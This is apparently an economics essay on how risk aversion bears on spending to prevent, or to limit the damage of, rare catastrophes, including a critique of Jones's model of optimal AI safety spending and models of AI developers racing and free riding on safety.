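None of these studies examined a loss that is both rare and ruinous. In the experiments by Masuda and Lee and by Lambregts and colleagues, the initial probability of loss was never below 10%, and participants could lose at most about €22. Ethical rules and research budgets make larger losses hard to study. Flu can kill older people, but the vaccination data cover a familiar illness, a free vaccine and a single country.

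The same preferences may not produce too little prevention when the loss is rare. A person with an α of 0.9, who spends too little in Masuda and Lee's experiment, would treat a cut in the probability of loss from 1% to 0.5% as a cut of about 0.73 percentage points, and would pay almost one and a half times the reduction in expected loss. More prudent people may likewise spend more than a risk-neutral person on preventing rare disasters, since risk aversion outweighs prudence in the one-period model when the probability is low enough.

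The experiments also concern mainly private losses, whereas preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone at risk. Suppose 1,000 people would each lose 100, and a measure costing 500 would cut the probability of that loss by one percentage point. The measure reduces each person's expected loss by only 1 but the group's by 1,000, so it is worth buying if they share the cost. Mayrhofer and Schmitz make a similar point about flu shots, which also protect other people, and see this as a possible reason for governments to intervene even if people who refuse the shots are acting on their own preferences.

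In *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, Lee and Masuda used an earlier version of their experiment to also study prevention that affects other people. Prudence was again associated with less prevention, whatever the timing of the loss. But this experiment shows what individuals choose when others might pay instead. A government that taxes everyone to prevent a catastrophe faces a different decision, so it should not simply copy the amounts that people spend on their own protection.

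## How much to spend on AI safety in Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life. At that value, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up in response to COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

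These figures assume that the money removes the whole risk, whereas Jones's model allows for spending that removes only part of it. Its main result is that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to reduce a 1% risk of extinction, but this appears to depend on a mismatch of units.

### Extinction as a self-protection problem

In the model, people divide their income w between consumption and safety spending e during a period of several years. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability p(e). If it does not, people live out the rest of their lives, which gives them utility V, discounted by a factor β. They maximise

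u(w − e) + (1 − p(e)) βV.

The economist Danial Lashkari rewrites this as a choice with two states, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025). With a catastrophe, lifetime utility is u(w − e), because people have already consumed what they did not spend on safety. Without one, it is u(w − e) + βV. The first-order condition then has the same form as in the basic prevention model:

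−p′(e) βV = p(e) u′(w − e) + (1 − p(e)) u′(w − e) = u′(w − e).

The two middle terms combine because people pay in advance out of income that is certain, as in Menegatti's two-period model. The probability threshold of Jullien and colleagues therefore does not arise, and prudence has no separate effect.

Dividing βV by u′(w − e) gives the value of life in money. This is the fear of ruin from the earlier extinction model, but it covers only the years after the danger has passed.

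### Jones's assumptions and results

Jones assumes that spending can remove only a share q of the initial risk p₀, and that each further unit removes less than the one before:

p(e) = (1 − q) p₀ + q p₀ exp(−ae).

At baseline, the initial risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. The danger comes after ten years. Spending one year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk. Jones sets income w at 1 and measures e as the share of GDP spent in each of the ten years, so a = −10 × ln(1 − 0.5) ≈ 6.93.

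The value of life comes from the $10 million figure, which is about 180 times annual consumption per person. It describes a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. After ten years, this person has 30 years left, so Jones reduces the value to 135 years of consumption. People discount the future by 1% a year, which makes β equal to 0.904. With constant relative risk aversion θ, the first-order condition becomes

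exp(6.93e) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 0.904 × 135 × (1 − e)^θ = 4.23 (1 − e)^θ.

With Jones's baseline θ of 2, optimal spending on AI safety is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Case | Spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
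| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending does not always justify a larger budget. If spending one year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, people spend less because they need less money to remove most of the danger. They also spend less than in the 50% case if it would remove only 20%, because the money achieves too little.

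In the last row, Jones includes the welfare of a future generation as large as the present one. He gives each of its members twice the value of a living 40-year-old, because they have their whole lives ahead of them. All the other rows exclude people not yet born.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and it was zero in only 13% of the simulations.

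Each simulation finds the best budget for people who know the risk and how well spending works, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing either. Under expected utility, it should choose the budget that does best on average across all the simulations. With Jones's equations and ranges, that budget is almost 11% of GDP. This is higher than 8.1%, the average of the best budgets in each simulation, because spending too little does great harm in the simulations where the danger is high and spending works.

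### The effect of θ when the value of life is fixed

Jones's simulations all set θ to 2, so they do not show how the curvature of utility affects the result. Solving the condition above for other values of θ gives the following amounts.

| θ | Spending, % of GDP a year | Utility lost by giving up one more unit, compared with no spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8 | 1.00 times |
| 1 | 18.0 | 1.22 times |
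| 2 | 15.8 | 1.41 times |
| 4 | 12.9 | 1.74 times |

People with more curved utility (a higher θ) spend less on preventing extinction. This matches the earlier comparison, where everyone places the same value on life before spending and a higher θ only increases the utility lost from large payments. When spending is 15.8% of GDP, a person with θ = 2 loses 1.41 times as much utility from giving up another unit of consumption as when spending is zero.

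The decline from 20.8% to 12.9% therefore reflects the rising cost of forgone consumption, not risk aversion alone. The payment comes out of today's income, which is certain, so θ also measures dislike of uneven consumption. Huber's approach would separate this from risk aversion, but Jones's model does not.

Curvature also does not affect whether people should spend anything. When e is zero, (1 − e)^θ equals one for every θ, so the first unit of spending is equally worthwhile regardless of curvature. The value of θ matters little compared with the other assumptions. Halving the initial risk lowers spending by 7.5 percentage points, almost as much as raising θ from 0 to 4.

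### Accepting danger in exchange for growth

Curvature matters far more in Jones's earlier model, which concerns how much danger people should accept for the sake of growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but also brings a 1% chance of extinction. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and people choose only how many years to use AI.

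One more year of use raises consumption by 10% and costs a 1% chance of losing everything. It is worth it as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption c, is

v(c) = u(c)/[c u′(c)].

For today's Americans, Jones sets the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption at 6, based on figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. The ratio rises as people become richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10. How much richer they must become depends on θ.

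| θ | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v(c) rises by one whenever the logarithm of consumption rises by one, so consumption must grow 55-fold for v(c) to rise from 6 to 10. With θ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1 when today's consumption is 1, so the same rise in v(c) requires only 57% more consumption. If each year of use instead brings a 2% chance of extinction, people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth five times consumption. A year of life is already worth six times consumption, so they should not use the AI at all for any θ in the table.

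Lashkari points out that evidence on how the value of life varies with income suggests a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8. At these values, Jones's growth model is no longer a useful guide to policy. If θ is 0.5 and the annual risk is 1%, a year of life becomes worth fewer years of consumption as people grow richer, so its value never reaches ten years of consumption. Every further year of using AI raises expected utility, even as the chance of survival falls towards zero. In the model of safety spending, the same θ gives optimal spending of an unremarkable 19% of GDP.

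Both models fix the value of life at today's level of consumption. A higher θ makes gains in consumption above that level less valuable and losses below it worse. People with a high θ are therefore reluctant to risk extinction to become richer, but also reluctant to give up a large share of what they have now to reduce the risk. They are more likely to support a safety measure if it slows future growth than if it requires high taxes today.

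Even people with a high θ may accept considerable danger if AI also saves lives. In slides from August 2025, Jones reports that people with θ = 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved ordinary mortality. They would then gain extra years of life, whose value does not shrink with θ the way the value of extra consumption does.

### A missing factor of ten

The spending model's result of 15.8% appears to include one year of safety costs but ten years of benefits. The following calculation uses the equations in the March 2025 working paper, but is not Jones's own.

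Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP in total. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending at the recommended level removes two thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.41 years' GDP. People would therefore pay almost four times what the risk reduction is worth to them. Everyone in the model, even a person with θ = 0, would be better off spending nothing.

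The mismatch arises because the model treats ten years as a single period. Income w is 1 for the whole period, so one year's GDP counts as 0.1, and Jones uses this convention to calculate how well spending works. But the value of life enters the condition as 135, which is measured in years, when it should be 13.5, measured in ten-year periods. Jones's definition of V gives the same figure. V adds up utility over future periods, and a person with 30 years left has three of them. If a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption (180 divided by 40), each period is worth 4.5 times a period's consumption, and three periods are worth 13.5 times a period's consumption.

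With this value, the first-order condition becomes

exp(6.93e) = 0.423 (1 − e)^θ.

The left side is at least 1 and the right side is at most 0.423, so the equation has no solution with positive spending. The first unit spent on safety yields only 0.42 units of benefit and later units yield less, so the best budget is zero for any value of θ.

We can check this without the first-order condition. Jones states in the August slides that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. After discounting, the remaining 30 years of life are worth about 122 years of consumption, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth 0.0025 × 122, or about 0.3 years' GDP. This is less than a third of the amount spent.

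Jones treats the units correctly in the introduction to the working paper. He divides the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk by the 10 to 20 years over which they would pay it, and gets 5–10% of income a year, but the model omits this division.

The next table compares the two versions for different initial risks, with all the other assumptions at baseline.

| Initial risk of extinction | Working paper's equation, % of GDP a year | With the factor of ten restored |
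|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 39.5 | 15.8 |

Spending is now worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%. Of the cases in Jones's list above, only the one that counts a future generation still justifies any spending, at about 4.9% of GDP. In the simulations with a risk of up to 2%, the share in which it is best to spend nothing would rise from a third to roughly 85%. A government that had to choose one budget for all these simulations would also do best to spend nothing.

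Jones's main results have stayed the same since the working paper. The abstract of the published chapter repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports the same average of slightly more than 8%, and also a third of simulations with no spending. If these figures come from the same equations, they need the same correction.

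The correction shows that a 1% risk is not enough to justify large budgets under Jones's baseline assumptions about how well spending works, but it does not show that AI safety is a poor use of money. Many experts believe the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, the corrected model still supports spending 8.3% of GDP a year, about twice what the United States gave up during the pandemic.

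### Doubts about the probability

The corrected result depends heavily on whether the risk is 1% or 5%, so the reliability of such surveys matters. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect the answers, including overconfidence, sensitivity to how a question is framed and a tendency to compress probabilities. Lashkari also quotes Dietterich, a former president of the AI research association AAAI, who objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

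Lashkari also asks what happens if people dislike not knowing the probability. Such people might choose the budget that does best under the worst probability they consider possible. Someone who thinks the initial risk could be anywhere from 1% to 10% would then act as if it were 10%. In the corrected model, they would spend 15.8% of GDP, while someone sure that the risk was 1% would spend nothing. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ambiguity aversion favours prevention when spending reduces every possible probability in the same proportion, as it does in Jones's risk function.

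Another difficulty is that Jones's model has a single decision at the start, whereas people will learn about the danger while they are spending. Lashkari sketches an alternative in which people see new evidence in each period and then decide again how much to use AI and how much to spend on safety. They could begin with a modest budget and raise it if the danger turned out to be greater than expected. Or they might spend more at first, if early research helped them learn how great the danger was.

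### What counts as a catastrophe and what it is worth

Lashkari questions the comparison with COVID-19, which killed identifiable people and had fairly clear economic costs. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what spending on safety would achieve. Climate change may be a closer parallel, although its trends are more predictable. Lashkari estimates that the US currently spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on reducing the danger from climate change.

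An AI catastrophe might also leave people alive. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, a concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment from work. The value of a statistical life does not measure these losses. Survivors would still need money, so the results for extinction would no longer apply, and risk aversion could again lower spending on safety if that spending came out of their savings.

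Jones assumes that even the loss from extinction equals the sum of the losses of everyone now alive. Lashkari asks whether the end of humanity is the same as the death of all individuals. Someone who cares about future generations or human culture will think it is worse. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) examines how much governments spend to prevent extinction and finds that they behave as if it mattered less than the sum of individual losses.

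Chevalier's example is asteroid defence. In 2022, NASA's DART mission showed that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path. Chevalier estimates that American efforts have halved the risk of an impact that would kill the US population. Over ten years, this lowers the probability by about 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 of 340 million American lives on average. The efforts cost about $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life. Jones's comparable figure, adjusted for the ten years before the danger, is $7.5 million.

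If we put Chevalier's lower figure into Jones's baseline model, the best budget is zero even without the correction to the units. But the lower figure describes what governments have done, and may not reflect what citizens want. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against a very unlikely event.

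### Safety spending or slower development

Jones treats AI development as given and lets people choose only the safety budget. Lashkari objects that the two are hard to separate, since most proposed safety measures also affect how fast AI develops. Lashkari puts total US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP in 2025, so spending 15.8% on safety would be many times that amount.

Pausing AI is an example of a measure that does both. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a pause to Jones's growth model. In this version, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a six-month pause for safety research lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause also makes people wait longer to become rich.

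According to the post, the pause is worthwhile only if utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. Although people with a high θ care less about becoming very rich, they would also use the AI for only a short time, so a lower annual risk protects them for fewer years.

### A cost-benefit test for particular measures

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid many of these difficulties by asking a narrower question. They ask whether the benefits to Americans of a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters exceed its cost, rather than what the best budget would be. The answer does not depend on θ or the shape of p(e), because they need only the package's cost and how much it lowers the risk.

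Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk from the three sources at about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade. Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

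They then value this reduction as follows:

1. At least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. For 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

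The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if future generations do not count. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

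The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large number of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They do not derive this number from evidence on the individual measures. The estimate has some room for error, since on their most cautious assumptions the package would break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.062 percentage points.

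This assumption also explains most of the difference between Shulman and Thornley's conclusion and the corrected version of Jones's model. Their package costs about 1.3% of one year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that amount would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction they expect. The comparison is inexact because they consider three kinds of catastrophe, not all of which would cause extinction. Jones's risk function barely allows for cheap measures that work unusually well, because it has a single parameter for effectiveness and the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth. If a few inexpensive measures can remove a noticeable part of the danger, they may be worth funding even when the initial risk is 1%.

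AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemize. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. In the May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or $100 billion, on safety. By Shulman and Thornley's standard, that amount would have to lower the probability by about 1 in 6,500.

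## Preventing an AI catastrophe or limiting its damage

Safety spending in Jones's model can only make an AI catastrophe less likely, but governments and companies can also pay to make one less severe. If two measures cost the same and reduce the expected loss equally, every risk-averse person prefers the one that makes the loss smaller to the one that makes it less likely. However, damage limitation is useless if everyone dies, and it mostly protects whoever buys it. Prevention protects everyone at risk, so each developer or government has a reason to leave the cost to others.

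### What each AI safety measure changes

Most AI safety measures mainly change either the probability of a catastrophe or its severity, and some change both.

| Measure | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Probability | Makes models less likely to pursue harmful goals |
| Testing before release | Probability | Finds dangerous behaviour while the developer can still fix it |
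| Withholding a model | Probability | Keeps a dangerous model away from users |
| Emergency response | Severity | Contains the harm once an incident has started |
| Backup systems | Severity | Keep power, water and payments running if an AI system fails |
| Medical stockpiles | Severity | Protect and treat people if someone uses AI to make a biological weapon |
| Monitoring with a shutdown procedure | Both | Stops some incidents before they do harm and ends others sooner |
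| Release to a few users first | Both | Gives fewer people the chance to misuse a model and exposes fewer people to its failures |

Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, sorts defences against cyberattacks in the same way. Firewalls and staff training make a successful attack less likely, while backups and recovery plans limit the damage.

Prevention can require a company to give up revenue as well as spend money. Suppose a developer shelves a new model just before release because it fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. The developer gives up whatever the model would have earned until a safer replacement is ready.

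How risk aversion affects a company's decision to withhold a dangerous AI model depends on when the harm would have come. If the AI model would have earned money for months before causing harm, withholding it leaves the company poorer whether or not the harm occurs, just as spending e does in the basic model. If the harm would have come at once and ended all sales, the company gives up revenue only if nothing would have gone wrong. Withholding the AI model then resembles hiring the lawyer who collects a fee only after winning, and a more risk-averse company is always more willing to do it.

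### Two measures with the same average benefit

Suppose a planner with wealth of 100 faces a 10% chance of losing 60. The planner can spend one unit to cut either the probability to 8% or the loss to 48. Either measure lowers the expected loss from 6 to 4.8, for an average net gain of 0.2.

| Action | Chance of loss | Wealth if no loss | Wealth after a loss | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
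| Nothing | 10% | 100 | 40 | 94.0 |
| Prevention | 8% | 99 | 39 | 94.2 |
| Damage limitation | 10% | 99 | 51 | 94.2 |

Every risk-averse planner prefers the smaller loss. To see why, set aside a 90% chance of ending up with 99, which both measures provide. In the other 10% of cases, damage limitation leaves the planner with 51 for certain. Prevention leaves 39 in four fifths of those cases and 99 in the remaining fifth, which also averages 51. The difference in expected utility is therefore

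0.1 × [u(51) − 0.8 u(39) − 0.2 u(99)].

The bracket compares a sure amount with a gamble that has the same average, so it is positive for any risk-averse person. The same argument works for any probability and loss, provided the two measures cost the same and one cuts the probability by the same proportion as the other cuts the loss.

Boyer and Dionne (1983), in *Riscophobie et étalement à moyenne constante*, proved this result by showing that the gamble a person faces after prevention is a mean-preserving spread of the one they face after damage limitation. This is stronger than showing that damage limitation reduces the variance more, because a risk-averse person does not always prefer the lower variance. In Boyer and Dionne's example, one gamble pays 12 with a probability of three quarters and 24 otherwise, and another pays 10 or 20 with equal probability. Both average 15. A person with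 logarithmic utility prefers the first, although its variance is higher (27 against 25).

The advantage of damage limitation grows with risk aversion. The next table shows how much guaranteed wealth each planner would consider as good as each option.

| Action | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0 | 91.2 | 81.0 |
| Prevention | 94.2 | 91.9 | 82.6 |
| Damage limitation | 94.2 | 92.6 | 87.6 |

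The planner with logarithmic utility would prefer prevention only if the same unit of money cut the probability to about 7.1% or less. For the planner with θ = 3, it would have to cut the probability to about 5.1% or less. That planner would pay one unit for damage limitation rather than take the cut to 8% for free.

Boyer and Dionne apply the result to road safety. They assume that seat belts make accidents less serious and that lower speed limits make them less frequent. If each policy reduces expected damage by 10% at the same cost, every risk-averse driver prefers the seat belts. A government that lowers speed limits instead would have to compensate drivers to leave them equally satisfied, and the compensation rises with their risk aversion. Boyer and Dionne do not consider whether people drive differently once they feel safer.

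The result holds even if damage limitation is unreliable, as long as its average effect is the same. Suppose an emergency plan fails 20% of the time, leaving the full loss of 60, and otherwise cuts the loss to 45. The average loss after an incident is still 48. Prevention is like the most extreme plan of this kind, which removes the whole loss 20% of the time and does nothing otherwise. A risk-averse planner prefers any plan that spreads the same average benefit more evenly, as long as it never makes the loss larger.

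Boyer and Dionne also considered someone who divides a fixed budget between preventing a loss and limiting its damage. A risk-averse person spends less on prevention and more on damage limitation than a risk-neutral person does. Spending an entire AI safety budget on prevention therefore needs a justification, such as evidence that prevention is much more effective for the money or that the catastrophe would leave no survivors.

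### How each kind of spending affects the other

Preventing a catastrophe and limiting its damage each make the other less valuable. Prevention reduces the expected loss by the drop in probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so it is worth less when the loss would be smaller. Damage limitation reduces the expected loss by the damage avoided multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe, so it is worth less when a catastrophe is less likely.

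In the example, cutting the probability from 10% to 8% saves 1.2 on average, and so does cutting the loss from 60 to 48. Once the planner has taken one measure, adding the other saves only 0.96. Since each measure costs one unit, a risk-neutral planner should buy either of them but not both.

Very risk-averse people facing a near-total loss are an exception. The person with wealth of 200, a 2% chance of losing 199 and θ = 3 would pay only 0.29 to halve the probability, because if the loss occurred, the payment would come out of the one unit they had left. They would pay about 2.7 if an existing measure had already reduced the possible loss to 99.5. Damage limitation can therefore make prevention affordable by ensuring that victims can survive.

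The two kinds of spending can also affect each other's cost. Chong points out that prevention and recovery may compete for the same staff and budget, which makes each more expensive as the other grows. They may instead share fixed costs. For example, a developer can use records of everything its AI agents do both to find faults before release and to trace an incident afterwards.

In Chong's model, a single decision-maker minimises the cost of protection plus the average loss in the worst cases. Averaging over a smaller share of the worst cases gives more weight to extreme outcomes. In one example, the loss is 1 and its initial probability is 30%. The decision-maker can reduce the loss to as little as 0.2 and the probability to as little as 5%, at a rising cost.

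| Cases considered | Chosen probability | Chosen loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 30% | 1 |
| Worst 40% | 27.8% | 0.995 |
| Worst 30% | 24.0% | 0.982 |
| Worst 20% | 30% | 0.93 |
| Worst 1% | 30% | 0.93 |

A planner who considers only the worst 20% of cases spends nothing on prevention. With a 30% chance of loss, all of those cases include the loss, and they still do if prevention lowers the chance to 25%. Prevention helps this planner only if it lowers the chance below 20%, which costs too much in this example. A planner who considers only the worst 1% cannot benefit from prevention, because the chance never falls below 5%. An extreme focus on the worst outcomes can therefore lead a planner to abandon prevention, even though it would reduce the average loss.

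### Extinction leaves no damage to limit

If a catastrophe would kill everyone no matter how people prepared, the only useful spending is on prevention. Boyer and Dionne's comparison does not apply in this case because spending cannot reduce the size of the loss.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, distinguishes extinction from disasters such as wars and depressions because nobody would be left to rebuild. The loss would include all the consumption and wellbeing that would otherwise have followed.

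Some measures that limit the damage of smaller disasters, such as stockpiling masks and drugs for a pandemic, also make extinction less likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic, and a 10% chance that such a pandemic kills everyone. The probability of extinction is then 0.5%. If stockpiles halve the chance that the pandemic kills everyone, the probability of extinction falls to 0.25%.

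Whether a measure counts as prevention depends on which loss we mean. Stockpiles may do little against an AI system that is trying to kill everyone and can adapt to human defences. They are more useful against accidents and human misuse, where some people are likely to survive the initial harm.

### Who benefits from each kind of spending

A developer that discovers its model is dangerous and withholds it protects everyone the model could have harmed, including its competitors, whereas a hospital that buys a backup generator protects mainly its own patients.

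Suppose ten countries, each with wealth of 100, share a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 60. One country can spend one unit either to reduce its own loss to 48 (damage limitation) or to cut the shared probability to 8% (prevention). Both are worth 1.2 on average to the country that pays. Damage limitation is still worth 1.2 to the ten countries together, but prevention is worth 12. A risk-averse country that considers only itself chooses damage limitation. If prevention cost 2 instead of 1, no risk-neutral country would buy it alone, although the group would gain six times the cost.

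Countries can make a different choice if they share the price of prevention. If each pays 0.1, those with logarithmic utility prefer prevention to spending one unit each on damage limitation. Countries with θ = 3 still prefer damage limitation, because a loss of 60 would lower their utility so much that reducing it matters more than saving 0.9. They might choose differently if they could spend the nine units saved between them on further prevention.

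Leigh calls humanity's survival a global public good. Each government can hope that others will pay for AI safeguards or systems that detect dangerous pathogens, since it will benefit even if it pays nothing. People not yet born also benefit, but they cannot vote or help pay.

This distinction between private and shared benefits has exceptions. A vaccine stockpile protects the country that buys it, but it also protects neighbouring countries by slowing the spread of disease. Governments may also neglect measures that mainly protect their own citizens. Leigh notes that many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment when COVID-19 arrived, despite several earlier outbreaks. Free riding cannot fully explain that shortage. The costs of preparing are immediate, but the benefits may come only years later, if at all.

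### Two developers who can harm each other

Kunreuther and Muermann (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, study two people who can each suffer a loss that spreads to the other, like neighbours in a block of flats where a fire can start in either home. They also cite the power failures of August 2003, which began in Ohio and did their worst damage hundreds of miles away.

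Their model also fits two AI developers. Suppose each has wealth of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each loses 60 if it happens, whether one or both of them cause it. Without prevention, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Each developer can pay 4 to halve its own chance of causing one.

| Who pays for prevention | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss per developer | Average cost per developer, including prevention |
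|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19% | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| One | 14.5% | 8.7 | 12.7 for the one that pays, 8.7 for the other |
| Both | 9.75% | 5.85 | 9.85 |

Both developers would be better off if both paid 4. But paying reduces a developer's own expected loss by only 2.7 if the other doesn't pay and 2.85 if it does, so neither pays. Each payment would reduce their combined expected loss by at least 5.4.

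When developers can choose any amount of spending, Kunreuther and Muermann's model gives the condition for each developer's best choice as

−p′(e) (1 − p) L = 1,

where p is the other developer's chance of causing a catastrophe. The factor 1 − p appears because a developer's own care is useful only if the other does not cause a catastrophe anyway. If the two agreed on their spending and spent equally, they would instead continue until

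−p′(e) × 2(1 − p) L = 1.

The factor of 2 counts the benefit to both. Without an agreement, they spend too little.

The first condition also implies that each developer has more reason to spend on prevention when the other is careful. If prevention cost 2.8 in the example, a developer would pay for it if the other did, because the benefit would be 2.85, but not otherwise, because the benefit would be only 2.7. Both developers could therefore remain careful or both remain careless, depending on what each expected the other to do.

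More developers make the problem worse. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, halving one developer's risk would reduce its own expected loss by only 1.2, because one of the other nine would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), who started from airline security, found that each agent's incentive to protect itself can shrink almost to nothing as more of the others go unprotected.

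Liability can correct part of this. Kunreuther and Muermann find that people take more care if their insurance covers only part of each loss, or if they must pay for the harm they cause to others. *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly* (Hofmann, 2007) shows that a single insurer serving the whole market can set premiums that lead its customers to take the socially best level of prevention. Such an insurer gains when one customer's care protects another, because it would have to pay for both losses.

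These solutions work for losses that companies and insurers can afford to pay. The damages from a catastrophe that killed millions of people would exceed any developer's assets, so the developer would expect to pay for only part of the harm. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect compensation. For such risks, governments would have to act beforehand, for example by requiring tests or funding safety research.

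### Whether a more risk-averse developer spends more

Risk aversion makes no difference in Kunreuther and Muermann's basic model, because everyone buys full insurance at a fair price and so minimises the combined cost of prevention and premiums.

Without insurance, a more risk-averse developer may spend more or less on prevention, depending partly on how much danger comes from other developers. The next table shows the most that a developer in the example would pay to halve its own 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

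| Other developers | Initial chance of catastrophe | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, which has paid for prevention | 14.5% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| One, which has not | 19% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Nine, none of which has | 65% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Greater risk aversion raises a developer's willingness to pay for safety when there is one other developer, but lowers it when there are nine careless ones. This reversal comes from the probability threshold in the basic model, except that the probability now includes the danger from all the other developers. A developer that spends little on safety in a crowded and careless industry may therefore be very risk-averse.

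If prevention costs 4, two developers with θ = 3 might both pay or both refuse. One could improve the outcome for both by committing to pay first, because the other would then be willing to pay up to 4.5 and would buy prevention too. Two risk-neutral developers would instead need a subsidy, a rule or a binding agreement.

The threshold disappears if the catastrophe would kill everyone, including the developers. If we set the utility of extinction to zero, a developer that spends e maximises

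(1 − p(e)) (1 − p) u(w − e),

where p(e) is its own chance of causing extinction and p is the other developer's. The factor 1 − p multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect the best choice of e. The developer spends the same amount however careless the other is, and greater risk aversion raises that amount if nothing worse than extinction can happen. It still spends too little for society, because it counts only its own survival and not that of the billions of other people at risk.

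### Racing to build AI first

Developers also compete, and work on safety can slow them down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

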